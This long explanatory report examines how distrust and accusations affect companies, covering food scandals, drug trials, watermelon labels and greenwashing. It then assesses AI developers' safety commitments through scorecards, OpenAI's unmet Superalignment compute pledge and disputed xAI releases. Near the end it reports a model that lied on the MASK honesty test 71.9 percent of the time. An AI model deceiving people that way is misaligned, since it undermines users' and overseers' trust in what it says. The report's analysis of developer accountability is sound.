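Real scandals hurt innocent companies. In 2008 melamine, an industrial chemical that can cause kidney stones, turned up in Chinese milk and infant formula. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined Chinese companies' export data with government inspection reports. The export revenue of companies with contaminated products fell by 84 percent relative to the national trend. Other dairy companies' export revenue fell 64 percent as much, or by roughly half.

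Exporters that the inspectors had found innocent did no better than exporters they had never inspected, although few had been found innocent, so the comparison is imprecise. Foreign buyers may not have known about the inspections or may not have believed the Chinese government, and an inspection can't raise π in either case.

The damage to other companies was smaller in countries where people knew more about who was involved. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of companies with contaminated products, while foreign ones usually didn't. This suggests that critics who name the company that broke a promise do less harm to the others than critics who blame the whole industry. New exporters also suffered more than established ones, as one would expect if buyers rely on the group's reputation when they know little about a company.

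Even well-known companies can lose sales because of a competitor's misconduct. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that other German carmakers' annual sales were 34.6 percent lower than they would have been without Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, and that consumers valued those carmakers' cars at an average of $2,057 less. American car buyers presumably knew that BMW and Volkswagen were different companies, but they may have wondered whether all German diesels had the same problem.

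Both studies measured what buyers did, but neither shows that the innocent companies then behaved worse, which the argument also requires. A dairy exporter that has lost half its revenue might lower its standards because quality no longer pays, or it might work harder to prove that its milk is safe.

### Doctors and industry-funded trials

Sales fall after a scandal for many reasons, so it's useful to know whether people discount good evidence purely because of who paid for it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this by asking 503 specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of clinical trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

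According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But they had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had funded it, and Petrie-Flom Center (2012) notes that this was true even of large, well-designed trials. Kesselheim and colleagues thought a trial's rigor should matter more than its funding.

Doctors who discount every industry-funded trial but still prefer the rigorous ones are not blanket skeptics, and a drug company still gains by running a rigorous trial. Suppose, for example, that disclosing the funding lowers doctors' credence in a good trial from 0.8 to 0.6 and in a bad one from 0.3 to 0.2. Discernment, the gap between the two, falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, so the incentive is weaker but most of it remains.

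The discount may also have been reasonable. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) takes the doctors' side. Drug companies' trials reach favorable conclusions more often than other trials do, and internal documents released in lawsuits show that companies have reported results selectively. Readers can check whether a drug company's published trial or an AI developer's published safety test was well designed, but not whether the company ran others and withheld the results.

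Two later experiments did not find the effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of 75 real trials. The doctors' confidence was 0.2 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, when the summary named the drug company as the funder. The experiment was only large enough to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a modest drop in confidence.

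Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet when asked about industry funding in general, they agreed fairly strongly (6.9 out of 10) that it makes research less valid. The trial's result affected their ratings more than the disclosure did. When the new drug did better, they rated the trial 0.8 points less credible than when it didn't.

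The results may differ because Kesselheim's doctors knew the experiment was about funding. The French and Dutch doctors didn't, and may have paid little attention to the funding line.

The Dutch result is a reason to be careful with surveys about trust in AI developers. People who say they distrust an industry don't necessarily discount a particular claim when they read it. If the public is like the psychiatrists, blanket skepticism may be more common in opinion polls than in the decisions that affect developers. But the psychiatrists were reading about methods and results they were trained to judge. Most people who hear about a developer's safety tests get a sentence or two in the news, so they have little besides the company's name to judge by.

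### Watermelons

The best evidence on how companies respond to distrust comes from an experiment with 60 watermelon sellers, each in a different market in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang (Bai 2024, *Melons as Lemons*). Sweet and bland watermelons look almost the same from the outside. In a test, sellers could pick out the sweeter ones better than chance, but their customers couldn't. On average, households said they would pay 28 percent more for a premium melon.

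That looks like a good opportunity for an honest seller, but nobody was taking it. Each stall sold one pile at one price, and 98 percent of households said no seller in their market was consistently better than the others.

Bai suspected that customers' low expectations were to blame. If customers don't believe a seller who says some melons are better, the seller has to sell good ones at ordinary prices until they change their minds. To test this, Bai randomly gave sellers in 40 of the markets one of two labels for eight weeks in the summer of 2014. Both had the words "premium watermelon". One was a sticker, which anyone can print, and the other was cut into the rind by a laser machine that costs about $8,000.

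Sellers got the labeling for free and chose which melons to put it on. Customers didn't know it was free. In an earlier survey, people were willing to pay 23 percent more for a melon with the laser label than for an ordinary one, but only 4.5 percent more for one with the sticker, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of those who preferred the laser label said it was more credible because it would be expensive and difficult for a low-quality seller to forge. People distrusted stickers, partly because counterfeiters had often faked quality certificates.

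All the sellers agreed to offer a premium pile and a normal pile for the first two weeks. After that they could do as they liked. Surveyors tested the melons with a sweetness meter, and 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and how much they liked it.

The sellers without labels went back to a single pile almost as soon as they were allowed to. Most sellers with labels kept two piles. The laser sellers' premium melons were sweeter than the sticker sellers' by about half a degree on the meter, which is enough to taste. Laser sellers earned 30 to 40 percent more than sellers without labels, while sticker sellers earned no more. Some sticker sellers put the label on everything except a few obviously bad melons.

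The quality result is fairly solid, but the profit result is weaker because it compares groups of about ten sellers. In a test designed for small samples, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 6 or 11 percent, depending on whether one adjusts for differences between the markets. The profit figures also don't account for the extra effort sellers put into finding good melons.

Bai used the households' diaries to estimate their trust in the sellers. At the start, customers saw a 0.24 probability that a laser seller could supply better melons, but only a 0.04 probability that a sticker seller could. One satisfying melon raised these to 0.40 and 0.09. By the same arithmetic, a sticker seller would need about three satisfying melons in a row to reach a laser seller's starting level of trust. Even a skilled seller can't count on that, since Bai assumes that only about 63 percent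 of the melons such a seller picks are sweet. The typical household bought one melon a week, so the season could be half over before honesty became profitable.

Half of the sellers in each group could also earn a bonus of 100 yuan, about a day's profit, if their premium melons passed two surprise sweetness checks in a week. The bonus improved quality under both labels. When Bai withdrew it without warning, laser sellers kept up the quality, while sticker sellers lost about two-thirds of the improvement, although that estimate is imprecise. As we would expect from Levine's model, the temporary bonus had a more lasting effect where customers were ready to notice better quality.

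A year after the experiment, however, the researchers found 57 of the sellers, and none was separating melons by quality. At the profits they had been making, a stall would have needed about 12 years to pay for its own laser machine. Bai also thinks customers may have learned to trust the laser label, which they took for a supplier's brand, instead of the seller. If so, the sellers had no reputation of their own to preserve once the label was gone.

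The problem looks easier for large AI developers than for fruit sellers, because the developers can afford expensive signals, sell under their own names, and expect to stay in business. A developer that paid for years of outside evaluations would keep whatever trust it earned, as the company that invented the laser label did when it later sold branded melons in several cities.

But Bai warns that if the laser labels could be rented at a low price, sellers of bad melons would use them too and the labels would become worthless. Watermelon buyers would soon find out that a label was misleading, because they eat the melon. People who trust a developer's promise to guard against biological weapons may never learn whether it kept that promise, or may learn only after a disaster. Making them more trusting at the start, as the laser label did for melon buyers, could therefore reward a careless developer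 for years.

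## What did accusations of greenwashing do to companies?

Companies' promises to cut emissions resemble AI developers' promises to test their models, in that most are voluntary and outsiders can only partly check them. Environmental groups have spent decades accusing particular companies of greenwashing, which means presenting environmental performance as better than it is. The environmental record is therefore a good place to look for whether such accusations make companies promise less or behave worse.

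### Why a good reputation can be a reason to keep quiet

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modeled how a company responds when activists punish greenwashing. The company in the model misleads people by publishing good news and leaving out the bad, but it never lies. Lyon and Maxwell think real greenwashing usually works this way. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it, all of which sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

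The company in the model has two projects, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. Everyone knows how likely its projects are to succeed.

1. For each project, the manager may or may not learn the result before the public does.
2. The manager publishes all the known results, some of them or none. Outsiders can verify whatever the manager publishes.
3. Investors decide what the company is worth, allowing for what the manager might be hiding.
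4. If the company has announced a success and said nothing about its other project, activists may investigate. If they find a hidden failure, they punish the company, for example by organizing a boycott.

The activists punish a company only for announcing a success while hiding a failure, not for failing or staying silent. So the threat of punishment affects only a manager who knows of one success and one failure.

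Suppose a success adds 100 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and the manager has a 50 percent chance of learning each result in time. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two such companies, one whose projects succeed 90 percent of the time and one whose projects succeed 30 percent. Each figure is the company's expected value after any penalty.

| What the manager publishes | Strong company (90 percent) | Weak company (30 percent) |
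|---|---|---|
| Only the success, with no activists | 182 | 118 |
| Only the success, with an expected penalty of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Both results | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing, with activists watching | 155 | 35 |

Without activists, both companies announce the success and hide the failure. Neither does this when activists impose an expected penalty of 100. The weak company publishes both results, because investors expected so little of it that one success out of two is good news. The strong company publishes nothing. Investors assume that its projects probably went well and that the manager hasn't learned the results yet, so silence hurts it much less than admitting to a failure.

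The activists have stopped both companies from greenwashing, but the public now knows more about the weak company and less about the strong one.

The strong company can do this only because investors think its manager may not know the results. If they thought the manager almost certainly knew, they would take silence as a sign of failure, as they do in the unravelling argument about disclosure. In this example, the strong company would publish both results once the manager's chance of knowing each one rose above 89 percent. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to install systems for measuring their environmental impact. Managers may resist, because they could no longer claim that they didn't know. A law requiring AI developers to run a particular safety test would remove the same excuse.

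Lyon and Maxwell use two oil companies to illustrate the danger of making environmental claims. BP often talked about its efforts to reduce global warming. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave it a mock award for best greenwash, because its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign highlighted renewable energy and left out its major efforts to find more oil. Exxon was among the loudest skeptics about climate change, yet attracted less attention from activists. An oil executive might have concluded it was safer to claim nothing. But this is only one pair of companies, and the activists may have had other reasons for choosing BP.

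There is better evidence that pressure makes companies with poor prospects say more. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon's competitors wrote more, as well as Exxon itself. Lyon and Maxwell cite a later study of five major environmental incidents, including the Exxon Valdez spill, that found the same pattern each time. These were accidents, not accusations of greenwashing, so they show how companies respond to closer scrutiny of their whole industry.

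The model predicts only what the company will say. It can't be used to test whether pressure changes conduct, because the company's chance of success is fixed in it.

### Companies that hid a certificate

In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) tested whether companies that perform well on sustainability keep quiet about it. They studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which is meant to recognize companies that lead on sustainability. They searched the members' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014 for any mention of their membership.

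*Strategic silence*, by Carlos and Lewis in the LSE Business Review, reports that 15 percent of the index's members publicized their membership in 1999 and 78 percent did in 2014, probably because the index had become better known. Environmental groups were accusing companies of greenwashing throughout those years, so the accusations didn't silence companies in general.

But companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or a similar problem were less likely to mention their membership. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 years in a row and said so in its sustainability report every year except the two when it faced a lawsuit over plans for a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

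Carlos and Lewis's findings suggest that companies kept quiet because they feared looking hypocritical, and not simply because lawyers tell companies in court to avoid the subject. Companies withheld news of their certificate when the threat to their reputation directly contradicted what the certificate implied. The effect was stronger for companies with better environmental reputations, and where audiences understood and valued the certificate. A general instinct to keep a low profile wouldn't explain this pattern. The pattern is also close to what Lyon and Maxwell predict, since the companies with the most to lose were the most inclined to keep quiet.

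Advanced Micro Devices kept its place on the index while it was silent about its environmental performance. By that measure, at least, its performance didn't collapse when the company stopped getting credit for it. But this is one company over two years, and it could expect to resume advertising after the lawsuit.

### Why a hypocrite fares worse than someone who said nothing

Companies' reason to hide real achievements depends largely on whether people judge a hypocrite more harshly than others who behave the same way. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies of what people dislike about hypocrisy.

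The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes studies of how condemning bad behavior affects a person's reputation. In one, 619 people read about situations such as a student cheating on a take-home exam or a runner using performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if they didn't know what the character did in private. In another, condemning bad behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

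People were correspondingly harsh when the condemnation turned out to be misleading. They thought less of someone who condemned illegal music downloads but secretly made them than of someone who downloaded music illegally and lied about it.

"Honest hypocrites" condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. People judged them no worse than those who did the same thing and said nothing about it. Confessing to an unrelated misdeed didn't help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people resent hypocrites for getting credit they don't deserve.

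This would explain why a company might prefer never to have made a promise it then breaks. A company deciding whether to announce a promise faces a larger penalty for falling short than for poor performance alone, because it will also have claimed credit. This also suggests that a company could protect itself by admitting its failures before anyone else finds them.

Admitting in advance that you might not keep to a standard seems to be received less well. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants, some of whom judged people who said things like "It is sometimes okay to lie" and acted accordingly. It concludes that people can judge this flexible stance more harshly than hypocrisy. An honest hypocrite confesses to a lapse but still upholds the standard, whereas someone with a flexible stance proposes a lower one. If audiences treat companies the same way,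 a company that makes an accurate but heavily qualified promise may get less credit than one that promises too much.

However, all of these studies were about individuals. People may expect less honesty from a company than from a teammate, and so feel less betrayed when it is dishonest.

### How common is greenhushing?

Greenhushing means keeping quiet about real environmental targets or achievements. The best-known figures come from *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), a report by South Pole, a Swiss company that sells climate advice and carbon credits. For the report, a market research firm surveyed 1,220 organizations, nearly all with more than 1,000 employees and each with somebody in charge of sustainability. Of these, 23 percent did not plan to publicize their science-based targets, which are emissions targets meant to match what climate science requires.

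The next edition, South Pole's *Destination Zero* (2024), covered 1,400 similar companies in 12 countries and called greenhushing "the new normal". Of these companies, 44 percent found climate harder to communicate about than before, and 58 percent of that group were saying less about it. That comes to about 26 percent of all the companies surveyed.

South Pole's press release, *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024), gives a different base for the 58 percent, the companies that found it as hard as before or harder. That would make the share about 39 percent. Both figures are well short of the majority South Pole's chief executive mentions in his foreword.

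Grist, an environmental news site, went further, reporting that some 70 percent of sustainability-minded companies were deliberately hiding their climate goals. South Pole gave that figure only for companies listed on a stock exchange and for those aiming to reach net zero by 2030. Even for these groups, the figure is hard to reconcile with South Pole's other numbers. Listed companies made up 64 percent of the sample, so 70 percent of them would be 45 percent of all the companies surveyed.

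On a similar question in both editions, the share of companies that didn't plan to publicize their science-based targets fell from 23 to 18 percent.

It's also unclear how much of the silence concerned real achievements. In the 2024 edition, 81 percent of companies with net-zero targets said they were on track to meet them, and South Pole itself wondered whether this was realistic. Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing the rest from the atmosphere, and some companies planned to reach it by the end of 2024. It isn't greenhushing when a company stops talking about such a target because it has privately realized it will fall short.

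In *'Greenhushing' is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan examined 300 British hotels and found no sustainability information on 62 percent of their websites. Only 2 percent of the hotels' social media posts mentioned the subject. Some of these hotels may have had nothing to report, and others may have thought that guests cared more about other things when choosing a room. The omission is more telling for hotels with an environmental certificate, since they had something to report. Booking.com displayed the certificate, but the hotels' own websites often explained little about it.

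The researchers then interviewed marketers in accommodation, food and wellness businesses. Some feared accusations of greenwashing. Others weren't confident that their environmental measures worked, or relied on a certificate to inform customers. Interviews like these are good evidence that fear of accusations is a real motive, but they don't show how many hotels would say more if the fear went away.

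NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* disputes that there is a trend. NewClimate, a research group that rates companies' climate plans, objects that nobody independently validated the answers South Pole received and that greenhushing has no agreed definition. It had analyzed the strategies of more than 70 companies since 2022 and found no sign of them retreating from clear, well-supported statements. It did see several, including Nestlé, Danone and Volvo Group, step back from carbon neutrality claims based on buying offsets, which are payments for somebody else to cut or absorb emissions. Danone dropped such claims for brands like Evian and promised to cut methane emissions from its fresh milk by 30 percent by 2030.

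If companies typically respond by replacing dubious slogans with targets that people can check, accusations of greenwashing have worked as intended, because the companies' claims become less misleading and more useful. A survey that measures only whether companies are communicating less would count this as greenhushing.

NewClimate's evidence also has a gap, because its companies are among the largest in the world. A World Economic Forum article (2022) quotes an expert who says that about 160 large companies are thought to produce 80 percent of global emissions, and that all of them face so much scrutiny that they are unlikely to go quiet. Smaller companies, and large ones in countries with weaker norms about sustainability, can go quiet more easily. The NewClimate companies are probably a better guide to famous AI developers than the British hotels are, because those developers can't easily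 escape attention either.

### Laws, politics and customers

Critics are only one reason for a company to say less. South Pole asked the companies that were cutting back to give their reasons, and they could choose several:

| Reason for saying less | Share of companies cutting back |
|---|---|
| Changing regulation or stricter industry requirements | 57 percent |
| Scrutiny from customers | 45 percent |
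| Not enough data to support claims | 43 percent |
| Scrutiny from the media | 41 percent |
| No clear guidance on making claims | 41 percent |
| Pressure and scrutiny from investors | 38 percent |

If about 26 percent of the companies surveyed were cutting back, then only around 12 percent of all those surveyed were doing so partly because of scrutiny from customers, and around 11 percent partly because of scrutiny from the media.

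Unlike public distrust, a law against misleading claims penalizes what a company can't prove, so a company with good evidence should have less to fear from it. But South Pole thinks many companies treated the new rules as a ban on all climate claims. France has laws that explicitly limit greenwashing, and 82 percent of French companies in the survey admitted to saying less. Some of them presumably had good evidence and were being cautious. But 43 percent of the companies cutting back said they lacked the data to support their claims, and there is little reason to regret that they stopped making them.

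Conservatives in the United States had been attacking companies and investment funds for pursuing environmental and social goals, which is a different pressure from accusations of greenwashing. Yet 60 percent of American companies in South Pole's 2023 survey were talking about climate more. Grist attributes this to the United States having less regulation of environmental claims, and to the backlash mattering more to asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which had removed references to sustainability goals from their websites.

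Those answers may be out of date. By September 2025, Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* described net zero as a "political battleground", most visibly in the United States. A company that hides its climate target from hostile politicians is worried that they will believe it, so its silence isn't evidence about the effects of skepticism, even though a count of press releases wouldn't distinguish it from silence caused by skepticism.

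A sustainability claim can also put off customers who believe it. Inside Climate News' *‘Greenhushing’ Is On the Rise as Companies Go Silent on Climate Pledges* describes research in which most participants assumed that the more sustainable of two products would be less effective, without having tried it. A company that sells an effective green detergent might leave "green" off the bottle for that reason alone.

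### What happened to emissions

The most direct evidence suggests that some companies polluted less after being accused of greenwashing. The argument about blanket skepticism would be much more worrying if accused companies had polluted more.

*Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, a working paper on the INSEAD business school's website, studied companies that advocacy groups had accused of greenwashing. The groups mostly chose large, well-known companies that sold to consumers or produced oil and gas. They usually objected to misleading or false statements in labels, advertisements and public relations campaigns. Shareholders and the media reacted, especially when the accusation concerned an issue material to the company.

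*Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims* found that companies accused of environmental greenwashing disclosed less environmental information afterwards, and that companies accused of climate greenwashing reduced their greenhouse gas emissions.

The first result supports the prediction that criticism leads to silence. The second is the opposite of what we would expect if criticism made companies give up, possibly because an accusation about climate gives a company something specific to fix. Emissions can be measured, and the same campaigners can check them again the next year.

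It's harder to say how much of the fall in emissions the accusations caused. A company prominent enough to attract campaigners probably also has investors and governments urging it to cut emissions, so some of the companies might have done so anyway. If the companies reported their own emissions, disclosing less could also have made the figures less reliable. The result also covers only companies that were accused, not those that saw this happen and decided never to set a target.

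Companies that publish less good news about their environmental record don't always perform worse. The US Department of Energy let electric utilities voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions, and they could choose to report only on individual projects that had gone well. According to research that Lyon and Maxwell describe, the utilities that took part reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. The emissions of utilities that didn't take part fell.

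Broader figures are mixed. CleanTechnica's *Greenhushing* (2025) reports that more than 4,000 companies submitted climate targets to a large disclosure project in 2024, nine times as many as five years earlier. It also reports that 37 percent of companies were raising their ambitions, while 16 percent were lowering them. But ESG Post's *Corporate climate reporting slows, but investment momentum builds, BCG survey finds* reports that in a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,924 executives, only 7 percent of companies fully reported their emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, down from 10 percent in 2023. Fewer companies were also setting targets that covered all of these emissions.

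Grist's *Greenhushing explained* notes that BP and Amazon scaled back some of their climate targets at about the time other companies stopped talking about theirs. If we looked only at what companies said, we could confuse those that had given up with those that were quietly carrying on. We can't trace either the growth in targets or these retreats to accusations of greenwashing, because energy prices, politics and regulation were also changing.

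### Do honest competitors suffer?

An accusation against one company could also make people doubt its competitors. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the closest thing to direct evidence. Volkswagen had advertised its diesels as clean, and other German carmakers lost sales when that claim was found to be false. But Volkswagen had also cheated on government tests, which is far worse than exaggerating in an advertisement, and lower sales don't necessarily mean that buyers had stopped believing the other carmakers' environmental claims.

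Shoppers seem to be suspicious of green claims in general. A researcher in the Inside Climate News article says that labeling a product as sustainable makes people more likely to suspect greenwashing. That suspicion must affect some honest products. This doesn't show that dishonest competitors caused the suspicion, though they gave people grounds for it. In 2009 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined 2,219 products sold with environmental claims. By its count, 98 percent had misleading claims, such as ones that were vague, lacked proof, or promoted one green feature while ignoring a bigger problem.

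TerraChoice's standard was strict, since it faulted vague claims that could still be true. But if its figure of 2 percent was even roughly right, a shopper who ignored every green label would rarely have missed a sound claim. Such shoppers were a serious problem for the companies whose claims were sound, because those companies had paid for good evidence and were ignored along with the rest.

### Accusing one company and doubting all of them

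An accusation of greenwashing names a company and specifies what is wrong with a particular claim. The company can correct the claim, as Danone did, improve the conduct behind it, or stop making environmental claims. Each of these makes the accusation harder to repeat. None of them would satisfy a blanket skeptic, because nothing the company does will change the skeptic's mind.

This difference limits what we can infer about blanket skepticism from the environmental evidence. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, activists punish a company only when they have solid proof that it hid a failure, and investors believe any result it publishes. Even this careful, accurate criticism silences some good performers. Blanket skepticism would presumably silence more of them, since they would also get no credit for the results they did publish. But the fall in emissions among accused companies came from criticism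 that was specific enough to act on, so we can't assume that general distrust would have the same effect.

Real critics are less careful than the ones in the model. If they accuse honest companies as readily as dishonest ones, honesty doesn't protect a company, and the accusations start to have the same effect as blanket skepticism. The managers who told Nieto-Garcia and colleagues that they feared accusations of greenwashing may have thought this was already happening. The expert in the World Economic Forum's article says that when people yell at a company for not reaching its goal fast enough, "that creates an incentive to be a little quieter".

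Lyon and Maxwell advise activists who want more disclosure to target companies with poor prospects, because these companies respond to pressure by disclosing more. For companies with good reputations, they think it works better to make it widely known that the company has measured its performance. Applied to AI, this would mean criticizing careless developers for what they leave out of their safety reports, and asking well-regarded developers which tests they have run, so that they can't hide a bad result by pretending they never ran the test.

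## How well have AI developers kept their safety promises?

Nobody knows what share of their safety promises AI developers have kept, because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the companies and many promises are too vague to score. But observers can start with a few scorecards that compare developers using mostly public documents, and with a number of cases in which journalists or watchdogs looked closely at one promise.

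### Promises to the White House

The most direct attempt to measure compliance is the August 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions about whether the company stores the weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a program to detect insider threats.

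Two researchers separately answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their coauthors.

The average company got a yes on 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

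Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging either 17 or 23 percent, because the paper gives two different scores for Palantir. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 percent) and on red-teaming (35 percent). Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the risks the commitment listed. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with watermarks or similar methods, averaging 92 percent. Those that generate neither audio nor images got the points automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84 percent.

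The scores measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself, so they could be too high or too low. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have done real work on it, particularly on securing model weights, where companies have good reason to keep some details secret.

A yes can also overstate compliance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could also earn points for things it would have done without a promise. So the true rate of compliance could be above or below 53 percent.

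The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes companies as having "inconsistently fulfilled" their voluntary commitments. This adds little evidence, because the update cites only one study for this, presumably this one, since the best and worst categories are the same.

### How much the frameworks promise

A developer can have a clean record because it promised very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses developers' risk management, scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They compared twelve frontier safety frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

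Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33 percent. Meta got 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. (G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.)

These scores are very low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against industries with decades of practice. But they also calculated that a developer would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion. Most developers could therefore promise a good deal more without inventing anything.

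They gave less credit for "may" than for "will", and found that most frameworks use the weaker wording for pausing development. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Catching a developer breaking promises like these is very hard, which is one reason a shortage of proven breaches is only limited evidence that developers have kept their promises.

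The Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 left much less room for interpretation, and publishing a document takes little effort. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one by the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used evidence available by June 3, 2026, including the institute's survey of the companies. The scores are averages of the experts' grades, on the American scale where an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

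The table also includes scores from the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
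| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The same three developers led every time, in the same order and well ahead of the rest. Smaller changes are less informative. For example, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03. DeepSeek's score almost tripled and then halved within a year, and some of that movement may have come from the reviewers. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to safety incidents.

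Axios points out that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Four of the five lowest-scoring companies didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers knew less about them.

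Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That might explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not why the reviewers were still asking it to publish a full safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

A good score doesn't prove that a developer keeps its promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that it doesn't prove the developer's models are safe in use either. Scorecards can also disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the wording of frameworks and put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index puts Meta well below.

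### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to research how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, mostly from specialized chips.) Less than a year later, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the share at around 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

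The wording of the promise makes the case a little less clear. One of the people Kahn interviewed said OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If it meant the second, a team with 1 or 2 percent was on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team with three years to go, so this defense works only if the company then gave the compute to other people doing the same research. Kahn's reporting contains no sign that it did.

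OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained publicly that he had struggled to get compute, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They also described a greater emphasis on testing models under development.

The public learned about the shortfall because six insiders talked, at some risk to themselves. OpenAI's exit agreements then let it take back a former employee's equity for criticizing the company, though Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the agreements. If the six insiders had kept quiet, outsiders might still be giving OpenAI credit for the promise.

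Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score, using evidence from as late as seven months after it closed the team. They didn't use news reports or leaks, and the 20 percent pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments. Their score is a fair measure of how much OpenAI had published, but a poor guide to what the company does when a promise requires it to give up something as valuable as chips.

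### Rules for releasing a model

Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies, describes several disputed releases. We can't use these cases to estimate how often developers break their rules, because the Midas Project seeks out violations. But Gallagher's descriptions include the companies' answers.

xAI has the weakest record of the developers Gallagher discusses. As Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts, it published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months after the deadline. Under the new rules, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent.

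xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Even if xAI was right about the risk, a limit isn't worth much if the developer can decide that it doesn't cover the model that has just failed. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in just under the limit, at 49 percent.

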